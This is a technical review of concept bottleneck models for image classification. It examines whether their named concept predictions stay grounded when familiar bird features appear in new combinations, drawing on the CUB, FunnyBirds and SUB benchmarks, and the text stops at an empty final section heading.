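# Do concept-based explanations hold up when familiar concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations?

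## What does a concept-based model claim to show, and what is an unfamiliar combination?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts a list of concepts, which are properties that a person could name and check in the picture, such as "red beak" or "striped wing". It then predicts the answer, such as the species of a bird, from that list alone. Unlike the layers of an ordinary neural network, whose numbers nobody can read, a CBM's concept layer has a name for every number, so it also serves as an explanation of the answer.

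*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form, though the idea of predicting attributes first is older. The field has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

The explanation is useful only if the number named "striped wing" depends on the wing. This is much less obvious when a new picture combines familiar properties in a way that no training picture did than when it resembles the training pictures.

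### Two functions in a row

Each image *x* has a list *c* of *k* concept values and a label *y*. The concept predictor *g* predicts the concepts from the image, ĉ = *g*(*x*), and the label predictor *f* predicts the label from those predicted concepts, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). The whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the image can influence the predicted label only through ĉ. Usually *g* is a deep network and *f* is simple, often a single linear layer, which lets a reader see how much each concept contributed.

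A CBM can lose little accuracy by using named concepts. Koh and colleagues built one CBM that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts. Their best bird model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for a comparable network with no named concepts. It got 3.1% of the concepts wrong.

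The first benefit of a concept-based model is that users can inspect the concepts behind its answers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classified as a cherry because the model found "Red Fruit" and "Circular Fruit" in it. If the answer is wrong, the user can see whether the model misread a concept or drew the wrong conclusion from correct ones.

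A person who notices a wrongly predicted concept can also correct that entry of ĉ, and *f* then recomputes the label without retraining. This correction is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by filling in the true concept values. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

The remaining promise is that a model can recognize classes for which nobody has any pictures. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, pointed out that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and that labelled images exist for very few of them. Using a table that linked animal classes to 85 attributes, they found that a system with an attribute layer could recognize animals it had no training images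 of. Such a concept-to-class table lists the concept values that define each class, so one adds a new species by adding a row. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, treat this, along with naming the evidence, as the central promise of the approach.

The evidence that people benefit from seeing and editing concepts is mixed. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted photographs of two sparrow species. They got 73% right unaided, 79% when they saw the model's label, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could edit those concepts. Only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. Participants who could edit concepts were more likely to change those the model had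 wrong (33%) than those it had right (5%), although about a third of them never edited any. In the other study, people tried to spot fraudulent emails using concepts such as "time pressure", which are partly a matter of opinion. Accuracy was 83% with concepts and 81% with only the label, a difference that could be due to chance.

For the sparrow result, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and they checked the concept labels by hand. The study therefore measures the benefit of correction only for users who can see the evidence and take the time to look at it.

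### How the two stages learn

There are several ways to train *f* and *g*, and the choice affects what a concept score means.

In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* separately learns to predict labels from the *true* concept values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use. Sequential training is a halfway house: *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions. In joint training both learn at once, by minimizing

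label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose concept layer has names but no reason to deserve them.

On the bird data, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training. When predicted concepts were corrected, the independent model improved more and ended with the lower error. This makes sense because its label predictor learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies, while a joint label predictor learns from the scores *g* produces. In one x-ray model with too small a λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

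Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain why a concept score undermines correction as well as inspection when it is not grounded, meaning that it does not depend on the visible evidence for its concept. Suppose the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the picture. The label predictor then learns to treat that score as evidence about the species. When a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value has a different meaning from the one the label predictor was trained on.

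### Concepts as vectors, and concepts without labels

A list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to tell the classes apart, and a strict CBM pays for the gaps in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, addressed this by giving each concept a vector in place of a single score. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for concept *i*: one for "present", ĉᵢ⁺, and one for "absent", ĉᵢ⁻. It also computes a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and mixes the two:

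ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 when it is actually present, a person can correct this by setting p̂ᵢ to 1, and the label predictor then receives the pure "present" vector. CEMs use joint training, during which true concept values randomly replace predicted ones so that the model learns to respond to corrections.

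The explanation shows the user the concept probabilities, but the label predictor works from vectors, which can hold much more information about the image than "present, 90%". Information about the label that reaches the predictor this way, beyond what the named concepts express, is called leakage. Ordinary concept scores can leak too, since a score of 0.83 can carry more information than a yes.

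Other CBMs are trained without human concept labels. Many use CLIP, a pretrained network that maps images and phrases into a common space and can therefore score how well a phrase fits an image. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter in recognizing each class and filtered the resulting list. They then trained a layer on top of an existing classifier so that each unit's activation tracked CLIP's score for one phrase. Finally, they trained a sparse linear layer to predict classes from these concepts. The method scaled to ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, and reached 72% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76% for the standard network.

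In such a model, "striped wing" effectively means whatever raises CLIP's score for that phrase. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes these machine-made labels as noisy and often incomplete. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, see the dependence on CLIP as a limitation in itself and propose a way to convert a frozen classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP.

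### Two collections of birds

Most of the evidence comes from birds, because one can list the colours and patterns of a bird's parts.

The standard test bed is CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011. The technical report *CUB 200 2011* describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, and Caltech also lists the positions of 15 body parts among the annotations. The attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, applied the result to all its photographs and kept 112 of the attributes. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wing", even one whose wings are hidden. Such class-level labels became common practice, and this report returns to them later as a source of shortcuts. With these labels, the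 training data contains only 200 combinations of the 112 concepts, one per species.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoonish computer-rendered birds, which are less realistic than photographs but easier to control. Each bird combines one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allows 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 different birds. The dataset has 50 of these, drawn at random, as its classes, with 50,000 training and 500 test images that vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. Because a program assembles every bird, the concept-to-class table is correct by construction, and an experimenter can remove or swap any part. The other 2,542 birds can be used to test a model on new combinations.

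### What counts as an unseen combination

Compositional generalization means predicting correctly on unseen combinations of known concepts. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) give the example that a model that has learned from yellow apples and green bananas should recognize a green apple. Formally, they require that every combination in the test data has zero probability of occurring in the training data, and that the rules that produce images and labels from the underlying properties stay the same.

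For a CBM one can put it this way. A list of concept values *c* = (*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) is an unseen combination if

- no training image has exactly the list *c*, and
- for every *j*, some training image has the value *c*ⱼ.

The second line makes the test fair. A model that has seen many yellow crowns, and many blue jays with blue crowns, has had the chance to learn everything it needs for a blue jay with a yellow crown. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this bird, using images made with an image generator. A combination can also define a whole new class. Ngo and colleagues hold out ten of the fifty FunnyBirds classes at a time, chosen so that every beak, tail and wing still occurs among the other forty.

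If no training bird had a purple crown, a purple crown would be a new concept *value* rather than a new combination, and failing on it would be more excusable. In experiments by Camposampiero and colleagues, no model handled values absent from training, while nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations. Performance on new combinations fell in between, and was generally worse the less they shared with anything in the training data.

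Blur, noise and odd lighting degrade an image but don't change the combination of concepts in it. A blurred blue jay, for example, still has its blue crown. Ngo and colleagues therefore test nine such corruptions on familiar classes, separately from their tests on new classes.

A changed background is the case most easily confused with a new combination, and CBMs have handled it better than a standard network. Koh and colleagues pasted the CUB birds onto new scenes, so that each species had one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The standard network's species error was 63%, and the joint CBM's was 48%. They attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Several species have a "black wing", for example, so the concept appears against several backgrounds in training, which weakens its link to any one of them. This explanation does not apply when the misleading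 cue is another part of the same bird, because two parts that always occur together in training do so however many species share them.

### A red beak and a plain wing

A toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that in the training pictures every bird with a red beak has a striped wing, and every bird with a yellow beak has a plain one. The concept predictor has to report the wing. Here are two rules it could end up with:

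| Bird | In training? | "Look at the wing" | "Copy from the beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red beak, striped wing | yes | striped (right) | striped (right) |
| yellow beak, plain wing | yes | plain (right) | plain (right) |
| red beak, plain wing | no | plain (right) | striped (wrong) |
| yellow beak, striped wing | no | striped (right) | plain (wrong) |

Both rules score 100% on the training birds and on any number of new photographs of the same two kinds of bird, so an ordinary held-out test set cannot distinguish them. On red-beaked birds with plain wings, the first rule scores 100% and the second 0%. Koh and colleagues note in a footnote that, more generally, a model that has learned spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

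Let *w* be +1 for a striped wing and −1 for a plain one, and let *b* be +1 for a red beak and −1 for a yellow one. Suppose the model reports "striped" whenever the score *αw* + *βb* is positive. On every training bird *w* = *b*, so the score equals (*α* + *β*)*w* and the training loss depends only on *α* + *β*. On the unseen birds *b* = −*w*, so the score equals (*α* − *β*)*w* and the answer is right only if *α* is larger than *β*. The training data carry no information about *α* − *β*, so something else must determine it, such as the architecture or which of the two parts is easier to see.

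The second stage uses a table of three species. Species A has a red beak and a striped wing, and species B has a yellow beak and a plain wing. Species C, known only from its description, has a red beak and a plain wing. Given a picture of a species C bird, the copying model outputs "red beak, striped wing" and classifies the bird as species A. This explanation matches the table's entry for species A exactly, so a user who only reads the explanation will find it convincing, while one who checks the wing in the picture can catch the mistake and correct it.

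Ngo and colleagues show the same failure in FunnyBirds. Class 24, which they kept out of training, differs from the familiar class 10 only in its wing. For one class 24 image, a jointly trained CBM predicted the wing that accompanied the bird's beak in training and classified the bird as class 10. They chose this image as a clear example because the CBM copied only one part and a rival model classified the bird correctly, which was true of 49 of their 2,100 test images.

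## How can a model name concepts correctly without looking for them?

In the toy example of beaks and wings, nothing in the training pictures pushed the concept predictor to use the wing rather than the beak. CUB's class-level labels allow an even easier shortcut. They are the same for every photograph of a species, so a network that recognizes the species can get all 112 concepts right without examining any of them.

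### Reciting the concepts of a species

Write *T*(*y*, *j*) = 1 if the concept-to-class table lists concept *j* for species *y*, and 0 if it does not. Suppose the network's internal features already yield a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) for each species *y* given the image *x*. The concept predictor can then output

ĉⱼ = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) *T*(*y*, *j*), summed over all species *y*.

The linear layer at the end of a standard concept predictor computes this kind of weighted sum, so training only has to set the weights to the table's entries. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a lookup reaches 100% concept accuracy whenever the species is right, even with no evidence for the individual concepts.

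The lookup does not depend on joint training. Each species has its own list of concepts, so a concept predictor that learns to output the right list has in effect learned to identify the species, even if it never receives a species label. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't prevent this, because a list of 112 yes-or-no answers still identifies the species.

A lookup also makes few concept errors when it gets the species wrong, because similar species share most of their concepts. Koh and colleagues' best bird model had a species error of 19.9% and a concept error of 3.1%. A pure lookup with the same species error would match that concept error if the species it confused differed in about 17 of the 112 concepts. The model's error rates are therefore consistent with a lookup, though they don't prove it was one.

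### How often the labels disagree with the photographs

CUB also has image-level labels. For each photograph, one online worker marked which attributes were present and rated how certain they were of each judgement from 1 to 4. Comparing these marks with the class-level labels shows how often the class-level labels are wrong for individual photographs.

Published figures for how often class-level and image-level labels agree differ because they cover different sets of image-concept pairs. Saralajew and colleagues found agreement on about 82% of all pairs. Bader and colleagues found agreement of only 57.5% for 17 attributes, looking only at photographs of species whose class-level label for the attribute is "present". Most class-level labels are "absent", and these agree with the image-level labels much more often, which raises the average over all pairs. When Bader and colleagues counted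 all pairs for the 112 concepts, they got 82.5%.

A rough calculation shows that the figures are consistent. In the data of Saralajew and colleagues, 64–65% of disagreements are cases where the worker marked a concept that the class-level label lists as absent. The opposite case therefore makes up about 6% of all pairs. If the 57.5% held for all 112 concepts, about 15% of all labels would be "present". "Present" labels are therefore less reliable than "absent" labels, even though most disagreements involve "absent" labels.

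Saralajew and colleagues trace the disagreement to three causes. A bird's pose can hide its legs or tail. A majority vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females. The workers also made mistakes. For example, one marked body and tail concepts on a photograph that showed only a head.

A concept predictor that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82% on the class-level labels, whereas published CBMs score up to 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy far above 82% must come from cues to the species. A model could also exceed 82% by being right where a worker was wrong, but the workers' agreement with the class-level labels rises only to 84% when the comparison is restricted to labels of the highest certainty. Scores on the image-level labels also fit the lookup account. A perfect lookup would score 82% on them, and a CBM trained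 on class-level labels scored 81%, compared with 95% on the class-level labels.

### Predicting one concept from the others

A network doesn't need to recognize the species to take a shortcut. Raman and colleagues prove that correlations among the concepts can be enough. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly and still has to predict concept *j*. A known concept *i* can supply a rule of the form "if concept *i* has value *r*, answer that concept *j* has value *q*". Their Theorem 6.1 describes a set of such rules by three numbers:

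- *s* is the number of rules.
- *α* limits how often a rule is wrong when it applies: P(*c*ⱼ = *q* | *c*ᵢ = *r*) ≥ 1 − *α* for every rule.
- *β* is a minimum for how often a rule applies: P(*c*ᵢ = *r*) ≥ *β* for every rule.

There is then a predictor of concept *j* that uses only the known concepts and whose error is at most

*α* + (1 − *β*)ˢ.

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the rules in order and uses the first one that applies. If none applies, it predicts "absent". The term *α* covers the images on which a rule applies and is wrong, and (1 − *β*)ˢ covers the images on which no rule applies.

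If ten rules are each wrong at most 2% of the time and each apply to at least 30% of images, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.02 + 0.028 = 0.048. The predictor would then be right on more than 95% of images without using any information from the part of the bird that concept *j* describes.

However, the second term depends on an assumption that the theorem does not list. The proof multiplies the chances that each rule fails to apply, which is valid only if the known concepts occur independently, and bird features do not. If the same 30% of images triggered all ten rules, no rule would apply to the other 70%, and the second term would be 0.7 instead of 0.028.

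If the cues were independent, the example would also be much less interesting, because a predictor could do nearly as well by always giving the same answer. Two independent cues that each occur in 30% of images occur together in 9% of them. If one cue indicated "striped" and the other "plain", one of them would be wrong in every image in that 9%, far more than a 2% error rate allows. All ten cues would therefore have to indicate the same value, and concept *j* would have to have that value in more than 91% of images.

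The main conclusion survives without independence. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₛ be the shares of images to which the rules apply. The same procedure then has an error of at most

*α*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₛ) + the share of images to which no rule applies.

In the toy example, one rule predicts a striped wing from a red beak, and the other predicts a plain wing from a yellow beak. Together the rules cover every image, so the error is at most *α*. If one in fifty birds with each beak color breaks the pattern, predicting the wing from the beak is still 98% accurate.

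### Which concept gets learned

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but training may not find it. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, had already found networks that behaved this way. When they edited the bill out of a CUB photograph, their models still predicted, with high confidence, three concepts describing the bill. The models still predicted two of the three when the whole head was removed.

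One edited photograph is only an illustration, so they also rendered sets of 10,000 images, each image containing two to four shapes of six possible kinds. They varied the correlation between two shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), across the sets. They tested the models on images in which these two shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high throughout. Accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and with less training data it dropped at lower correlations.

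When the torus and icosphere always appeared together in training, the models detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. A model that reported an icosphere whenever it detected a torus would score roughly the same, since the two concepts agree in only about half of the uncorrelated images. The models also learned the torus better when it was paired with the cube, sphere or cylinder. The difference was less clear for other pairs. For the cube and cylinder, the accuracies were 70.5% and 74.4%, so the models learned neither shape properly.

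The toy example left open which of two equally good cues a network will use. In these experiments, the training labels treated torus and icosphere identically, yet the models consistently learned the torus, presumably because its shape is easier to detect. The results also suggest that a modest number of exceptions can be enough. If two concepts each appear in half the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that 5% of images, or 500 out of 10,000, contain exactly one of them.

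The dependence is harder to trace in real photographs. Heidemann and colleagues studied the digits 1 and 2 on German traffic signs, which had a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 barely changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. But in an ordinary test on signs with only one of the digits, accuracy was lower for the 2, which would suggest the opposite dependence. They suspect that the models also used other features correlated with both digits, which comparing concepts in pairs cannot reveal.

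*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) examined how networks represent correlated concepts, using handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. It checked whether each concept's vector lay closest to its partner's, as expected of two concepts that always occur together. In a CEM this failed for 13% of the concepts, so comparing a CEM's vectors is not a reliable way to find out which concepts occurred together in training. Researchers also look for concepts as directions in the internal activations of networks that have no concept bottleneck, and those directions matched every digit with its colour. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) treats this closeness between co-occurring concepts as a problem, because it makes a single concept hard to interpret in isolation.

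### Shortcuts, leakage and spurious correlations

Several neighbouring problems can look alike from the outside, since all of them are compatible with correct answers on the training data.

| Problem | What the model relies on | Concepts right in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence shortcut | Features that accompanied the concept, in place of the concept itself | Yes |
| Leakage | Label information in the concept scores or vectors that the concept names do not express | Often |
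| Ordinary spurious correlation | A misleading cue to the label, such as the background | The model may have no concepts |
| Reasoning shortcut | Concepts with unintended meanings that still lead to the right label | No |

Leakage and weak grounding can occur separately. A wing detector might depend only on the wing but give slightly higher scores to one striped species than to another. Its score is grounded, but it also leaks, because the label predictor can use the small difference to tell the species apart. Another model might base its wing score on the beak and output only a plain yes or no. That score has no fine differences to carry extra information, but it isn't reliable evidence about the wing. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also treats leakage and weak grounding as separate limitations.

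Fixing leakage does not necessarily fix the co-occurrence shortcut. Joint training encourages leakage because the label loss also shapes the concept scores. Training the concept predictor separately removes that pressure but leaves the shortcut in place, because the predictor can still satisfy the concept loss by relying on the beak. Raman and colleagues also tried a connection that bypasses the concepts, which other researchers had proposed to counter leakage, but concept predictions still depended on irrelevant parts of the image.

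A co-occurrence shortcut is a spurious correlation with a concept as the target instead of the label, which makes it harder to remove. A developer can crop out a misleading background, but the beak has to stay in the picture because the model needs it to predict the beak concepts. Raman and colleagues found that models can depend on the wrong part of an image even when the concepts are independent, so correlation is not the only cause of poor grounding.

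Inferring a hidden feature from visible ones can be reasonable when the user wants to identify a familiar species. A birdwatcher who sees only the front of a crow, for example, will assume that its tail is black. But Raman and colleagues argue that when a model predicts a concept this way, the prediction no longer shows whether the concept is present in the image. The inference is also wrong when a bird combines known features in a new way.

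### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The idea of reasoning shortcuts comes from research on models that combine a neural network with logical rules. Such a model usually has no concept labels and learns its concepts only from whether the rules produce the right answer. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, give the example of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. A network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 gets every answer right, although it misreads most of the digits. Comparing its readings with the true digit labels would reveal this immediately, but the same kind of check on familiar combinations would not reveal a co-occurrence shortcut, because its concepts are correct on all of them.

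A model that also has to learn the rule can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on pairs of digits that were (even, even), (odd, odd) or (odd, even), and left out (even, odd). A model can fit these data by turning even digits into 0 and odd digits into 1, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which match the training labels, but on the unseen combination it gives −1, which is wrong. The researchers call this a joint reasoning shortcut, because both the concepts and the rule differ from the intended ones. For digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 reasoning shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 joint ones when the model learns it.

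They also prove when a model must learn the intended concepts, up to a change of order or names. Their theorem requires that

- each image determines its true concept values,
- the concept values determine the label,
- the label predictor never gains confidence by hedging between two concept lists that lead to different labels, and
- no joint reasoning shortcut in which every set of true concept values always produces the same output fits the training data.

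Under these conditions, every model that fits the training data as well as possible has learned the intended concepts and the intended rule. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since it depends on the task and on which combinations the data contain. Photographs can fail to meet even the first condition, because an image that leaves the wing out of view does not determine what the wing looks like.

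In their experiments, how well models recognized digits depended heavily on the task. When models had to give the sum of the two digits, no shortcut was available, and a CBM without any digit labels recognized the digits with an F1 score of 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When the task was only to decide whether the sum was odd or even, the score for the digits fell to 0.09, while the score for the answers was still 0.90.

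Bortolotti and colleagues then tried common remedies on the odd-or-even task and on a task with rendered objects. The remedies were making the model reconstruct its input from the concepts, spreading its predictions evenly over the concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered versions of an image alike. None of them improved the concepts or the learned rule, even in combination, although contrastive learning did stop models from merging different concepts into one. Having to learn the rule only partly explains this, since both tasks allow reasoning shortcuts even when the model is given the correct rule.

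Supervision worked better, but only in combination. These are the F1 scores for the answers of a CBM trained without (even, odd) pairs:

| Supervision | Familiar combinations | Unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Supervising the rule meant training the label predictor directly on true digits and their correct answers. Without this supervision, a model trained with full concept labels could still learn a wrong rule that fit the familiar pairs.

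The good result in the last row is also partly due to the model's design. The model processed each digit separately with the same network, so it could not infer one digit from the other, and a digit looks the same whether its partner is odd or even. A bird classifier that processes the whole photograph at once can infer a wing concept from other parts of the image. Its concept labels cover only the combinations in the training set, where inferring the wing concept gives the same answer as detecting it.

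## What do models report when one feature of a known bird is changed?

Telling detection from inference requires pictures in which the usual inference gives the wrong answer. Bader and colleagues made 38,400 such pictures for their benchmark SUB (from "substitutions"). Each shows one of 33 CUB species with one feature replaced, such as a Cardinal with a needle-shaped bill or a White Pelican with a pink crown. The species and the features all occur in CUB, so researchers can run existing CUB models on the images without retraining.

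### Making a Blue Jay with a yellow crown

Image generators also have trouble with unfamiliar combinations. When Bader and colleagues prompted the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it produced a typical Blue Jay without the yellow crown.

Such a generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, following the text. The researchers' remedy, tied diffusion guidance, runs two of these processes from the same starting noise. One follows a request for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. The other follows a request for any bird with a yellow crown, which is much easier to draw. At each step the generator predicts the noise in both pictures. Wherever the two predictions are close, the method replaces both with their average, and elsewhere it leaves them alone. The share of positions that it averages, η, starts at 1 and then falls according to

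η = ((*t* − *t*_min) / (*t*_max − *t*_min))¹⁰,

where *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture). For colours and shapes, *t*_max is 0.9 and *t*_min is 0.2. The two pictures are therefore identical for the first tenth of the process, and by *t* = 0.83 the method averages only 35% of the positions. The Blue Jay picture picks up the yellow crown early and then develops the details of a Blue Jay on its own. The researchers throw the other picture away.

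Patterns are harder to transfer. For them, the full tie lasts for the first 40% of the process, and the second request names a species that has the pattern, such as a Brown Thrasher for a spotted breast.

Most of the remaining work was filtering:

- **Species.** The generator drew each of the 200 CUB species 20 times. The researchers kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognized every time.
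- **Attributes.** InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, had to read an attribute correctly in at least 90% of cases on CUB photographs. This left 45 attributes.
- **Images.** Each of the 33 × 45 = 1,485 pairings got 500 images. InternVL-2.5 answered a multiple-choice question about the changed feature, and the researchers kept the 50 correctly read images on which it was most confident. They dropped any pairing with fewer than 50, which left 831.
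- **People.** Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. The researchers removed attributes that were right less than 90% of the time, along with individual pairings that had gone wrong.

This left 768 pairings and 32 attributes (33 by another count in the same paper). The listed substitutions include grey, white, black and pink crowns but no yellow one, so the yellow-crowned Blue Jay illustrates the method but is not one of them. For the attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts, volunteers judged 98.9% of the labels correct, a far higher share than for CUB's own labels on single photographs.

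### What the concept bottleneck models reported

Bader and colleagues scored each model on whether it reported the new feature as present and the removed feature as absent. They could score new features only for the 17 attributes that are also among the 112 concepts. The last column gives concept accuracy on ordinary CUB test photographs for the attributes used in SUB. "Graded" labels record how certain the annotators were instead of a plain yes or no.

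| Model and training labels | New feature reported | Removed feature not reported | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| One network per concept, class-level | 0.39% | 100% | 78.3% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Independent CBM, class-level, graded | 12.9% | 94.0% | 84.8% |
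| Joint CBM, class-level, graded | 5.8% | 94.0% | 85.8% |
| Independent CBM, image-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Joint CBM, image-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| Independent CBM, image-level, graded | 11.2% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| Joint CBM, image-level, graded | 6.1% | 92.4% | 74.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

(The last figure for people is only the rate at which CUB's image-level labels agree with its class-level ones.)

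The independent CBM was right about these attributes 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, but it missed the new feature in most of the altered ones and still reported the removed feature in 48.4% of cases. For the yellow-crowned Blue Jay, a CBM listed exactly the concepts of a normal Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues conclude that the predictions are not grounded in the target concepts, and note that every CBM detected the new feature less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

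### Why a coin is the wrong comparison

A bird model should report "present" much less than half the time, because most of the listed features are absent from any given bird. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids yes-or-no questions about CUB's 312 attributes because a model that always answered "no" would score well.

The SUB scores of the set of separate networks, one per concept, show this effect. The set almost never reported a new feature (0.39%) and never reported a removed one. A model that marked nearly every feature "absent" would score the same way, so these results give no evidence that the set relies on the species. Bader and colleagues raise the same possibility for other models that score high on removed features and low on new ones.

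Adding the two scores removes most of this bias. A model that outputs "present" with probability *q* regardless of the picture will report the new feature with probability *q* and correctly leave out the removed one with probability 1 − *q*, so its scores add up to 100% whatever *q* is. The separate networks' scores add up to 100.4%, and people's add up to 190.8%.

The two scores sum to 92.4% and 88.3% for the two standard CBMs, below the total expected from a model that ignores the picture. Both models reported the removed feature more often than the one that replaced it. A general tendency to mark features absent can't explain this order, but reliance on the rest of the bird can. The sum is only a rough guide, because a model may be more likely to report some features than others. The two scores also may not cover the same images, since a bird's original feature is not always among the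 112 concepts.

With image-level labels, both models became more cautious and slightly better at telling the new feature from the old one, but they remained very far from human performance. The independent CBM's figure for new features fell from 40.8% to 32.8%, but its sum rose from 92.4% to 106.4%. The joint CBM's sum rose from 88.3% to 94.2%.

The CEM's sum of 132.9% suggests much better grounding than the others', but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 77.9%, about the same as that of the networks that nearly always predicted "absent". In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained a CEM that reached 96% concept accuracy on CUB. On SUB, it predicted the new feature in 32.6% of cases and correctly predicted that the removed one was absent in 52.3%, for a sum of 84.9%. The earlier CEM's advantage therefore probably came from how it was trained, not from representing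 concepts as vectors.

Alshami and colleagues trained six concept models three times each. These were a standard CBM, the CEM, models that predict concepts one after another, and models that learn how concepts vary together. The six reported the new feature in 28–34% of cases and left out the removed one in 50–61%. All six reported the removed feature more often than the new one, which makes this the best-supported result on SUB. One model's detection of new features varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 18 points) that its average is unreliable.

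### Some evidence gets through

If a CBM only recognized the species and output that species' usual concepts, it would never report the new feature and would always report the removed one, scoring 0% on both measures. The independent CBM scored 40.8% and 51.6%, so it can't be relying on this shortcut alone.

On ordinary photographs, the CBM made errors on 4.1% of the image-concept pairs. The score of the networks that nearly always answer "absent" suggests that about 78% of those pairs are labelled "absent". If so, the CBM wrongly reported an absent feature at most about 5% of the time. On SUB it reported the new feature 40.8% of the time, about eight times that limit.

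The network may partly detect the black crown and weigh it against everything else that indicates a Blue Jay. Alternatively, the black crown may make the whole bird look more like another species, so the network partly outputs that species' concepts. In the lookup formula, the change would then shift probability from one species to another. Bader and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation, in which the CBM falls back on the concepts of the most similar training class. The two scores can't distinguish between the explanations, because under both the new feature's score rises and the old one's falls.

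The generated images might also be responsible. Bader and colleagues' CBMs learned from photographs, and a generated image may differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network but that people don't notice. The generator also changed more than it should have in some cases, so some images differ from the real species in several features at once. Volunteers recognized the intended species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only 10. Bader and colleagues accept this because they mainly wanted the features to appear on a variety of birds.

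SUB lacks a direct control, which would be the same generated bird with its original feature, so nobody can separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the substitution. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built synCUB, a set of image pairs that differ in exactly one attribute. They use it to test whether units found inside vision networks respond to the change in the right direction, which is a different question from how a CBM scores.

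### Comparing the new value with the usual one

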